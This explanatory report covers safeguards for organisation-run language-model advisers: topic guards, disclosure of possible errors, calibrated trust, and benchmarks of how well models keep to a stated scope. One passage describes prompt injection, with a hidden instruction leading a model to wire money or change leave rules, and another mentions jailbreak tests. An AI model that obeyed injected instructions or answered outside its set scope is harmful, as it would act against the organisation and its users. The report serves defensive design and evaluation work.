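# Safeguards for language models used as decision support: topic guards, user disclosure and calibrated trust

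## Language models as advisers and the three safeguards

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. It can summarise a contract, draft a letter or answer a question, and many organisations now offer one to their staff, customers or patients as a source of advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on such products, which include service chatbots, medical assistants and employers' knowledge tools. Their users mostly have a task to finish, such as changing a booking or finding out what an insurer will pay for, and are not looking for mistakes.

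A system gives decision support when a person takes its output as advice and then makes the decision. The advice may be false, or it may be true but on a subject the organisation never meant to advise on. The person may also follow bad advice or reject good advice. Product teams have three main safeguards. They can restrict the model to a stated scope, tell users that its answers may be wrong, and decide task by task how much trust the model deserves and arrange the work accordingly.

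### How a model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a model. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the training procedure adjusts the weights a little when the network gets an example wrong. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

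The trained model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, one token is added to the end, and the process repeats. Many recent models write out intermediate steps this way before the answer, which helps with harder problems. This process doesn't look anything up. What the model has learned about pensions or parental leave is stored as patterns in its weights, and it produces text just as readily on topics it has learned nothing about.

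A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants Claude to accept such instructions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that a business may restrict Claude to the business's core use, and they compare the model to a new employee who follows a manager's reasonable instruction without being told the reason. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command, made up of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Both documents describe what the companies intend, but a system prompt can't guarantee it, because the prompt only makes some continuations more likely than others without ruling any out.

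For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 imaginary products. The prompt for a health-insurance explainer has the usual parts: the assistant's role (explaining cover, deductibles and claims), lists of what it may and must not do, and a fixed sentence for declining everything else. The assistant may explain what a deductible is. If a user asks for a guarantee that the insurer will pay for an MRI scan, it should decline and refer the user to the insurer.

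Many products also add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then write from the current policy rather than from what it learned in training. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat such passages as information, so that a sentence in a file that reads like a command does not override the developer's instructions.

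### Why a fluent answer can be false

A hallucination is plausible output that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem back to earlier translation software that produced fluent sentences with no basis in the original, and to earlier summarising programs whose output strayed from the source document.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation that compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. The sorting uses the probability that the model gives to each statement, in a set where half are true and half are false. The paper proves that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. The result holds where there are far more wrong answers than right ones,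 and where the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, as they tend to after pre-training. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but nothing about a stranger's name indicates which of 365 dates is their birthday. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

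An employer's rules on carrying over leave are more like birthdays than spelling, because nobody can work out from general principles whether the limit is three days or five. Many such rules have also never appeared in public text.

A model could answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks, the standard tests that developers tune models to score well on, discourage it. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, since at 90% the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. For an adviser on pensions, this surely reflects the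 consequences of a wrong answer better than the usual rule does.

Retrieval supplies facts that the training text lacks, so it should help most with these questions. But the search may return a wrong or outdated passage, or the model may mix up two policies. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that new training methods and access to tools make failures less likely but usually do not eliminate them.

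### One question, from message to decision

In an invented example, an employer's assistant answers staff questions about leave, pensions and health cover. An employee who earns £40,000 plans to return from parental leave to work three days a week, and asks the assistant whether the employer's pension contribution will change. Under the current policy, the employer pays 8% of actual salary. Her salary will fall to £24,000, so the contribution will fall from £3,200 a year to £1,920.

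Her message goes to the product's software, which places the system prompt in front of it. The topic guard acts at this point. A topic guard is any mechanism that detects requests or answers outside the product's stated scope and refuses or redirects them. It can be a few lines in the system prompt or a separate program. Pensions are in scope, so the question passes. The software then searches the policy library and gives the model two articles, which the model uses to write three sentences and a figure. The guard may also check this answer before the employee sees it.

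A disclosure is anything that tells users that they are dealing with AI or that its output may be wrong. In this product, it is a line of small print under the answer, with a link to the policy article. The employee reads the answer, may open the link or call the human resources (HR) department, and decides whether to ask for three or four days.

The team put the remaining safeguard in place when it planned the product, by deciding which tasks the assistant could handle alone and which needed review. For example, it might have decided that the assistant may explain the pension rule but that a pensions officer must confirm the figure before anyone's contract changes.

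In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model tool at a technology company with more than 300,000 staff. It searches the company's HR articles and returns a written answer with links to its sources, or plain search results if it lacks the material to answer. Of 25 employees surveyed, 13 never or rarely clicked the links. The sample is far too small to represent the workforce, and some of the 13 may not have needed to check because the answer was enough for their purposes. In interviews, staff described going to source documents, colleagues or HR when a question was complicated or important. "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," one said. Decision support should work this way, with the model's answer as one input among several.

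The other arrangement is automation, in which the system's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish systems that produce text for people to review from AI agents, which take actions themselves and so leave people fewer chances to step in. Askell and Carlsmith mention automated pipelines in which Claude deals with no human user at all. The invented assistant would be automated in this sense if it filed the employee's contract change on its own. Nobody would then read a warning or weigh the answer before it took effect, so safety would depend on the system's accuracy and the limits on what it can do. Decision support can easily turn into automation by accident, for example when an HR officer approves forty of the assistant's drafts in ten minutes, which is too fast to review them properly.

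### Which safeguard meets which failure

Suppose the employee asks the same assistant whether she owes tax on the rent from a flat she lets out, and it answers correctly. A notice about possible errors does not help here, because the answer contains none. But the employer has now given tax advice under its own name, on a subject where it has no policy articles and has done no testing, and the next answer about tax may be false. Only the topic guard addresses this problem. Lei and colleagues say that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control". That seems too strong for one correct answer about rent, though an employer that cannot keep its assistant off tax has little reason to expect it to stay within finer limits.

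The topic guard will let through a false answer to the pension question. Suppose the library still holds an article from before the policy changed, when the employer paid 8% of the full-time salary, and the assistant uses it to tell the employee that her contribution will stay at £3,200. Disclosure is meant to make her check the answer, but checking will not help if she only follows the link under it, which leads to the same outdated article. This is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. Ali and colleagues found that outdated and badly tagged articles caused some of the poor answers that staff blamed on the AI. A warning does not necessarily protect the organisation either, since a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information.

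Users may also ignore a correct answer. Another employee asks whether five unused days of leave carry over into the new year, and the assistant correctly says that they do. He has read the small print, remembers an older and stricter rule, and takes the five days in December although he wanted them in April. The topic guard doesn't apply here, and a more prominent warning would only have made him more suspicious. He lacks a reason to treat leave questions differently from pension questions. If the team had tested the assistant on 200 questions of each kind and found 198 right answers on leave and 170 on pensions (these figures are also invented), it could have told staff to act on the leave answers and have the pension answers confirmed. His trust would then be calibrated, meaning that it would rise and fall with the system's reliability on each task.

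### Which findings age

Models have improved fast, so error rates from older studies do not describe current models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave hallucinated answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about US federal court cases. Developers have long since replaced both models. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations generally became less likely in the year to February 2026, although systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

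Progress has been uneven, too. Models that write code sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five newer models did this. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model in a 2024 study. Stronger models have come out since. Neither an alarming figure from 2024 nor a general impression of progress can replace a product team's test of its own assistant on its own questions.

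Findings about people may last longer than findings about particular models. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual resources. Those models are now old too, and a newer one might ask better questions when a user leaves out a symptom. But most of the gap arose in the interaction between person and model, which a higher score for the model alone does not automatically improve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking or to miss what the system fails to flag, has an even longer record. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers documented it in aviation with systems that used no AI,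 and have since found it in people using AI for medical diagnosis. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, all of which a product team can influence to some extent.

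## Topic guards: setting the scope and enforcing it

A topic guard checks a request or an answer against a written policy. A request is in scope if the policy allows the product to answer it and out of scope otherwise, regardless of whether the answer would be true, useful or harmless. Lei and colleagues use the term operational safety for a model's ability to decline what such a policy forbids and still answer what it allows. Both abilities matter, because a model that declined every request would stay in scope but be useless.

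### Out of scope, harmful, manipulated or false

Content filters screen for violence, hatred, sexual material and similar harms. Whether a request is in scope is a separate question. Asking an employer's assistant for a limerick is harmless but out of scope, while asking it how to forge a doctor's note for paid sick leave is harmful but on a subject the assistant covers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which an assistant on a clinical research platform is meant to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a technically correct reply may breach regulations or professional norms.

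Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which somebody hides an instruction in material that the model should only read, such as an email that an employee pastes into the chat. OpenAI Guardrails, a software package of ready-made checks, has a separate check for this. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* explains that the check compares the model's actions with the user's request. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model tries to wire $1,000 to a stranger, the check stops it. But it would not stop an HR assistant from looking up the weather in Tokyo for an employee, because the employee requested it. A topic guard is meant to catch that off-topic request, but it may pass an injected sentence that raises the leave allowance to ten days, since the sentence is about leave.

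A false answer about leave will also get through, for the same reason. *Overview of Guardrails*, a guide from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), therefore lists off-topic requests, harmful content, injection and hallucination as separate problems with separate checks. A team that assumes one check covers all four may fail to guard against the other three.

### A scope policy for the employer's assistant

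For the invented assistant, a first version of the policy could read as follows.

- Role: answer employees' questions about this employer's leave, pension and health-cover policies.
- Allowed requests: explain a rule in those policies; work out a figure from a rule and the numbers the employee gives; name the form or team that deals with a request; reply to greetings and thanks.
- Forbidden requests: tax, legal, medical or investment advice; details about any other employee; changes to records; anything that the line above does not allow.
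- Fallback reply: "I can only help with leave, pensions and health cover. The HR desk can tell you who deals with this."

The policy uses a list of allowed requests and a list of forbidden ones. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard for systems of several AI agents, offers developers either list, both, or no restriction. A list of forbidden subjects can't be complete, because nobody can foresee everything staff will ask. A list of allowed subjects avoids this problem, but its boundaries are vague, and the most tempting mistakes occur there. So it makes sense to allow a few subjects, forbid the rest in general terms, and name each closely related subject that is forbidden, such as tax.

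The catch-all at the end of the third line matters because Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful by default when the developer's instructions neither cover nor exclude a request, and to judge what fits the spirit of those instructions. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service assistant for a software product gets a general coding question, and Claude can typically answer it. An employer that wrote only the role line could reasonably expect the model to help with a spreadsheet too.

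System prompts often say more about how an assistant should converse than about which subjects it should cover or avoid. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had a model write detailed system prompts for several hundred imaginary assistants. On average, a prompt contained five or six instructions on how the conversation should flow, two or three on allowed subjects and about one on forbidden subjects. Companies' chatbot instructions often have similar proportions, though people may write better prompts than a 2024 model did.

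A team can then test its policy with requests at different distances from the scope. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, uses four distances. For the employer's assistant, the nearest request would be a question about which pension fund to choose, which sounds reasonable, but the policy forbids it. The next would be a request for a job advert for a payroll clerk, which is HR work but unrelated to the assistant's duties. A question about how pension funds trade government bonds is further away, since it belongs to another field with a faint connection to the scope. A request for a soup recipe has no connection at all. Most of the test requests should come from the nearest group, because almost any guard will block clearly unrelated requests.

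### Three hard cases

An employee on £40,000 asks how much tax she will save if she raises her own pension contribution from 5% to 7%, and whether it is worth it. The policy allows the assistant to work out that her contribution would rise from £2,000 to £2,800 a year. But the tax saving depends on the rest of her income, and a financial adviser should judge whether the increase is worth it. The best reply gives her the £800 difference and refers her elsewhere for the rest. The policy therefore needs another line saying that when a request is partly allowed, the assistant should answer that part and name who can help with the remainder.

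A grey area remains because the employer's pension article may itself mention that contributions attract tax relief, and it would be silly to forbid the assistant to repeat its own source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a rule OpenAI has for its models that draws a usable line: "Provide information without giving regulated advice." Under that rule, the assistant could say that contributions attract tax relief, but applying this to the user's circumstances would be advice.

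Another employee writes that he has had chest pain since the morning and his left arm is numb, and asks whether to book sick leave or annual leave for the afternoon. The question is about leave, so a topic guard will pass it, and a model that sticks to its role will explain the sick-leave form. If the guard is strict about medical content, he may get the fallback reply instead. Both outcomes are dangerous, and the assistant should instead tell him to call the emergency services at once and mention leave afterwards, if at all.

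Anthropic says Claude should generally side with the business when its wishes conflict with the user's, unless doing so would prevent users from getting help they urgently need. A separate guard that blocks a message before it reaches Claude removes this protection, even though no one decided to remove it. The emergency rule therefore has to be in both the guard and the system prompt, and the guard has to apply it before checking the topic.

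The last case is a request for a four-line poem for a colleague about to go on parental leave. The request mentions leave and is harmless, and the model would write the poem well, but the policy doesn't allow it. A one-sentence refusal is enough. An employer might reasonably prefer to allow such poems, but it should do so by changing the policy, because a model that makes exceptions for whatever seems harmless will also make one for the question about rent and tax.

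The assistant can refuse the poem request because the employee loses nothing by it. It should redirect the employee when someone else can answer and is easy to reach, as with the tax question, and it should name that person or team. It should escalate, handing the conversation to a person itself, when the employee could be harmed by giving up or waiting. For example, a question about unpaid leave may turn out to be a report of harassment. Developers can write these routes into the guard's rules. *DynaGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model that takes its rules from the developer, includes a sample rule to call the sales team if a customer's budget exceeds $90,000.

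*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's policy assistant whose strict rules rejected valid questions because they contained an out-of-scope word. Its developers added a step that searches the approved documents for relevant keywords from the rejected question and, if it finds a match, offers a rephrased question that the user can click. For example, an employee who asks whether their tax code changes on parental leave might be offered a question about how parental leave affects pay.

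### Six ways to enforce the policy

Products combine several mechanisms, and their costs and weak points differ.

| Mechanism | Input | Output | Cost per message | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope rules in the system prompt | Policy and conversation | An answer, a refusal or a mixture | A longer prompt | The model answers anyway |
| Similarity score | Message and scope description | A number to compare with a threshold | Very small | A forbidden question on a neighbouring subject passes |
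| Trained classifier | Policy, with the message or the whole conversation | A label or a probability | One run of a smaller model | Questions unlike the training examples get the wrong label |
| Second model as judge | Scope description and message | A verdict and a confidence figure | A call to a second language model | Valid questions get blocked |
| Approved documents only | Message and document library | An answer based on passages, or none | A search, and the upkeep of the library | The model answers from passages that do not contain the answer |
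| Output check | Draft answer and policy | Release, correction or rejection | Another check and a delay | A false answer on an allowed subject passes |

Nearly every team begins with scope rules in the system prompt. Their one advantage is that the model writing the answer also has the policy in its context, so it can give the employee the £800 figure and decline the tax question in the same reply. Separate input checks can't do that because they pass or block the whole message. For mixed questions, a team should set those checks to let the message through and use the system prompt to specify which parts the model answers.

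A model can still answer a direct question when the rules forbid it. Sreedhar and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. Lei and colleagues report that restating the policy next to the question helps.

### Measuring similarity

The separate guard that needs the least computation measures how close a message is to a description of the scope. A small model, called an embedding model, converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two lists match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if the scope description is (3, 4) and a message is (4,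 3), both have length 5 and the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A message at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real lists are far longer, but the calculation is the same. The guard rejects messages that score below a threshold.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a similar guard in an assistant for railway engineers. It compares the question with the passages that the search found, rather than with a fixed description, and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. This catches vague and irrelevant questions as well as failed searches. Embedding models differ in how widely they spread their scores, so each team has to find its own threshold with its own questions rather than reuse 0.3.

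A question can be close to the scope description and still be forbidden. For example, the policy forbids "Which pension fund should I pick?", even though the question is very close to a scope description that mentions pensions. Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is easy to recognise as off-topic, while a question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking but is equally outside the assistant's job.

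Similarity can also select a rule instead of blocking a message. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers write out permitted courses of conversation, then uses embeddings to find the one nearest to the current exchange. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) points out that the choice of rule is therefore probabilistic, and so is the last step, in which the toolkit prompts a model to apply the rule. This is fine for controlling the tone of a conversation, but an employer that must never reveal one employee's salary to another should give the assistant no access to salary records.

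Another approach fits the gate only to in-scope requests, so the team doesn't have to anticipate every irrelevant question. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) develops such a gate and warns that it may wrongly reject requests from some groups of users or on some topics more often than others. For example, if the in-scope questions used to fit the gate come from head office, warehouse staff who phrase things differently may get more refusals.

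### A classifier that reads the policy

A trained classifier can take the policy as input, so developers can change the scope without retraining it. For example, NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control receives a system prompt with the topic rules, followed by the conversation up to the user's latest message, and returns either "on-topic" or "off-topic". In NVIDIA's sample, the rules forbid talk of travel and tourist destinations, the user asks about the most popular beach in Barcelona, and the classifier returns "off-topic".

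To set up the topic guard, a developer names the model in a configuration file, turns on the check for incoming messages and writes the rules. According to NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, the software then adds a closing instruction to answer with one of two labels. One of the document's sample rule sets also includes instructions to reply professionally and to redirect the user politely when they go off topic. The classifier can only output a label, so the team has to write the fallback reply separately and have the product's software send it.

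NVIDIA made the classifier by further training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on the data from *CantTalkAboutThis*. Sreedhar and colleagues had produced this data almost entirely with language models. They chose nine fields, including health, banking, insurance and taxes, and had a model invent 60 scenarios for each, such as helping someone schedule an eye exam. For each of the 540 scenarios, the model wrote a system prompt and two conversations that kept to it, 1,080 conversations in all. For each conversation, it then wrote five distractors (user messages that lead away from the task) and chose where to insert them. A standard refusal followed each distractor.

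They trained models on these conversations and tested them on banking, which they had left out of the training. They measured recall, the share of off-topic messages that a guard catches, and precision, the share of its catches that are off-topic. On distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, a trained model with 43 billion weights had a recall of 99%, compared with 74% for GPT-4 Turbo itself, which relied on the system prompt alone.

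They also asked two experts in dialogue systems to write 100 distractors by hand, five for each of 20 conversations. On these, recall fell to 75% for the trained model and 53% for GPT-4 Turbo. Recall for Mixtral, a smaller model without the special training, fell from 47% to 5%. Differences between the synthetic and expert distractors may explain these drops. Two thirds of the synthetic distractors broke the rule on allowed subjects, like a question about the history of the Federal Reserve in a banking chat. Only a third of the experts' distractors broke that rule, and the rest broke rules about the order of the conversation, forbidden subjects or tone. The experts' distractors were also more similar to the message just before them.

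The tested model closest to NVIDIA's product is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained on conversations that Mixtral wrote. It caught 81% of the experts' distractors, with a precision of 96%. With only 100 distractors, chance could move that 81% by about eight points either way. The scoring was also rather crude, because it looked for phrases from the standard refusal, such as "I am sorry", so a model that steered the user back in other words could count as having failed. The tested models were also chatbots that wrote replies, whereas NemoGuard only assigns labels. The figures are good evidence that training on such data helps and that tests with synthetic distractors overstate how well a guard works, but weak evidence of how NemoGuard will do on questions about pensions.

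A guard that sees only the latest message cannot enforce some rules. *BARRED* (2026), which trains guards for custom policies on synthetic debates and examples, includes, for example, a rule that the assistant must send a particular message when a user has repeated the same request three times. Long policies cause a separate difficulty, according to *LPG* (2026), because a guard has to find the clause that applies and base its verdict on it, and reasoning this out in words for every message takes time. The paper trains a guard to do the intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of in text.

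### A second model as judge

A team can skip the training and ask a general language model whether the message is in scope, as the off-topic check in OpenAI Guardrails does. According to OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the developer names a model, describes the scope in a sentence or two and sets a confidence threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. For each message, the model either flags it or doesn't, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The check stops the message if the model flagged it and the confidence reaches the threshold.

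The confidence score measures how sure the model is of its verdict, whether that verdict is on-topic or off-topic. In OpenAI's sample output, the message passes even though the confidence of 0.85 is above the threshold, because the model is 85% confident that the message is not off-topic. A model that writes "0.85" may not be right 85% of the time. A team can check this by running a few hundred of its own labelled questions through the guard and counting how often the verdicts are correct.

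How well a prompt-based topic guard works depends mostly on the description of its scope. "Questions about leave, pensions and health cover" would let through a request to recommend a pension fund, because it doesn't separate explaining from advising. NVIDIA's toolkit offers a similar prompt-based self-check, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* warns developers to treat the sample prompts only as a starting point.

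Every message now requires a second model call. The judge can write out its reasons, which helps during development but adds delay. OpenAI's *Custom Prompt Check* reports that, for a related check, leaving the reasons out cut the median delay by 40% on average, and by between 18% and 67% depending on the model, with no loss of accuracy. Sreedhar and colleagues found a small benefit from reasoning in an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. When it reasoned before replying, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.675 to 0.72 on the experts' distractors. A newer option is gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier with public weights that takes a written policy as its rule. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers can choose the reasoning effort, with more for policies whose rules interact and less for simple ones.

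OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes checks that run before the main model starts and others that run alongside it. When a check runs alongside the model, the employee waits only for the slower of the two, but the company also pays for answers to requests that the check then blocks. The developer should add a message to the conversation history only after it passes the check. Otherwise, the application sends the blocked request to the model with every later message.

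If the topic check fails to run, for instance because someone has mistyped the name of the judging model, OpenAI's software by default treats the message as acceptable and carries on. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode. It keeps the service available, but an assistant could run for weeks without a topic guard while appearing to work normally. A stricter mode raises an error instead. Whichever mode a team chooses, it should break the check on purpose once to see what happens.

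### Approved documents and checks on the answer

Another way to limit an assistant is to limit its sources. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's experimental assistant, answers only from guidance on the GOV.UK website. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, its operators filter out pages that are likely to contain personal data, refresh the database continuously and search no external sites. *About GOV.UK Chat* still tells users to double-check the answers. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the six criteria that the development team uses to evaluate the system. One is whether answers strictly follow the retrieved content, and another covers whether the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly.

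A search nearly always finds something, even if it doesn't answer the question. If an employee asks about the rental income from her flat, the search may return an article on relocation allowances, and the model may base its answer on that. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on questions whose answers were not in the documents supplied. In the best of five set-ups, the prompt told the model to consider whether the documents were credible and sufficient, and GPT-4o mini declined 43% of these questions while GPT-3.5 declined 33%. In the worst, GPT-4o mini declined 13%. Newer models probably do better, but the prompt made a large difference to the same model, so it is worth testing how often any product declines such questions.

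A document library also doesn't limit what users can ask the model to do with it. If the model retrieves an article on parental leave, it can still use it to write a poem about parental leave. Working products therefore add another check before the search. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a system for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. A short model call first sorts messages into on-topic and off-topic, letting greetings through and declining sales pitches and job applications. If a message passes but the retrieved passages don't contain enough to answer it, the system prompt instructs the model to say so and refer the user elsewhere.

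All these checks run too early to catch an answer that goes out of scope. For example, a model asked to explain the pension rule might do so and then add that a younger employee should choose a fund with more shares. That addition is investment advice, even though the question was in scope. A check on the output can catch it. In *Carolina Guide*, a separate component examines each draft, corrects minor breaches, rejects drafts with major ones and requires a minimum number of citations in substantive answers. The railway assistant applies its similarity measure again to the finished answer, with a threshold of 0.5.

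The main drawback of checking outputs is delay. Chat products usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, notes that an output check may force the product to hold the text back. For an HR assistant, a pause of a second or two is a minor drawback.

### Training a guard before there is any traffic

Most of these mechanisms improve with examples of real questions, which a new product doesn't have. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology Applied to Off-Topic*, describe a method that works without them and that GovTech has used for its internal applications. They first write a description of what the product is for, what would count as misuse and where the doubtful cases lie. They then have a language model generate examples of acceptable and unacceptable messages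 from this description. Finally, they train a small classifier on the examples, so the guard is in place before the product opens to users.

They define off-topic detection as a function F(S, U) that takes a system prompt S and a user's message U and returns 1 if the message is irrelevant to the system prompt and 0 if it is relevant. Because S is an input, one classifier can serve many products. They used GPT-4o to generate more than 2 million pairs of system prompt and message. Each request produced a system prompt with both on-topic and off-topic messages, in a fixed, machine-readable format. To diversify the examples, they varied the lengths, supplied random words as seeds and rotated the real system prompts shown as samples.

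They trained two kinds of classifier, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. The bi-encoder passes the system prompt and the message separately through an embedding model with 33 million weights, then uses added layers to relate the two results and produce a probability that the message is off-topic. The cross-encoder joins the two texts and processes them together from the start. It tends to be more accurate for short texts, while the bi-encoder can handle longer system prompts with slightly less compute. Both are much smaller than NemoGuard, which has 8 billion weights.

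Chua and colleagues compared them with other methods on 17,201 pairs that they had held back.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o with an added line in the system prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six example messages | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 |

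Cosine similarity was seldom wrong when it flagged a message, but it missed more than half of the off-topic ones. The judge missed hardly any, but 5% of the messages it flagged were valid. That share would be higher in a product where nearly all messages are valid, which is why GovTech's guide describes wrongly blocked questions as the main drawback of untrained judges.

The trained classifiers had an advantage on this test because GPT-4o wrote both the test and their training examples. The researchers therefore also tested them on pairs from other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores stayed at 0.99. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, recall was 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. The researchers call these results consistent, and the scores are still high. But a recall of 0.94 instead of 0.99 means that six times as many off-topic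 messages get through, and the only change was which model wrote the test. Sreedhar and colleagues saw a much larger drop when people wrote the test. GovTech's classifiers would probably also do worse on messages written by people.

Chua and colleagues also tested the guards on harmful requests and jailbreaks (messages designed to make a model ignore its rules), reasoning that both are irrelevant to any sensible business prompt. On one public test set, the bi-encoder caught 82% and the cross-encoder 68%. This is a useful extra, but a topic guard is no substitute for a guard built to stop attacks.

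The most serious limitation comes from how "off-topic" is defined. The classifiers learn to judge relevance, but the hardest messages for the employer's assistant are both relevant and forbidden. A question about tax relief on pension contributions, for example, is directly relevant to a system prompt about pensions. The researchers also acknowledge other limits. Synthetic examples may not match what real users write, particularly in several languages. The classifiers judge one message at a time, so a follow-up such as "and what about tax?" is judged without its context, and they do slightly worse on short messages. If the system prompt is open-ended, almost nothing is irrelevant to it. According to the model card, *Off-Topic Classification Model*, the cross-encoder accepts at most 514 tokens, which is enough for the employer's short policy but not for one with a page of worked examples.

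An employer could therefore use GovTech's published classifiers as a first filter to catch requests for poems and Python code, and have its HR staff write about a hundred near misses by hand to see which get through. Under the method, once the assistant is live, the team would label samples of real questions and retrain the classifier on them.

The team also has to choose a threshold. GovTech's applications typically block a message when the probability that it is off-topic exceeds a value between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that a question about carrying over leave scores 0.05, the poem scores 0.97 and a question about tax relief on pension contributions scores 0.5. Any threshold in that range lets the leave question through and blocks the poem. A threshold of 0.4 also blocks the tax question, while a threshold of 0.6 lets it reach the model, leaving only the system prompt to prevent the model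 from giving tax advice. Chua and colleagues suggest that developers could attach a warning to messages with middling scores instead of blocking them.

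## How well topic guards hold

The best public evidence on how often models obey scope rules in the system prompt comes from OffTopicEval, a benchmark that Lei and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wrote their 21 imaginary assistants for this benchmark.

### What OffTopicEval tests

The assistants include a bank's help desk, a travel booker, a medical appointment scheduler and an HR helper. A model receives the system prompt for one role at a time and answers or refuses three kinds of question in each.

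GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each one was in scope. Every assistant gets the same 3,351 plain out-of-scope questions, which are short items from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to world religions. For the third kind, a model reworded each exam question for each assistant to look like routine work in that assistant's field, without changing the underlying question. A human reader could still easily tell that it was out of scope. This produced 70,371 reworded questions in English alone.

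Real off-topic messages differ from exam questions. The help desk in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* has to decline sales pitches and vendor registrations, and the employer's assistant will mostly get honest questions that are only slightly outside its subject, like the one about tax relief. Refusing a plain exam question is therefore a minimum requirement, while the reworded questions are closer to a test of deliberate misuse.

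The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean, 2AR / (A + R), of A, the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and reworded out-of-scope questions. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 98.38% of plain out-of-scope questions and 63.35% of reworded ones. Its R is (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87, so its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04.

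A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model that refused everything would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. The score also gives reworded questions the same weight as plain ones, which is a lot for a staff assistant whose users have little reason to disguise their questions. On plain questions alone, GPT-5 would score 98.7.

### The results

These are some of the results in English, in per cent except for the score.

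| Model | Score | In-scope accepted | Plain refused | Reworded refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |
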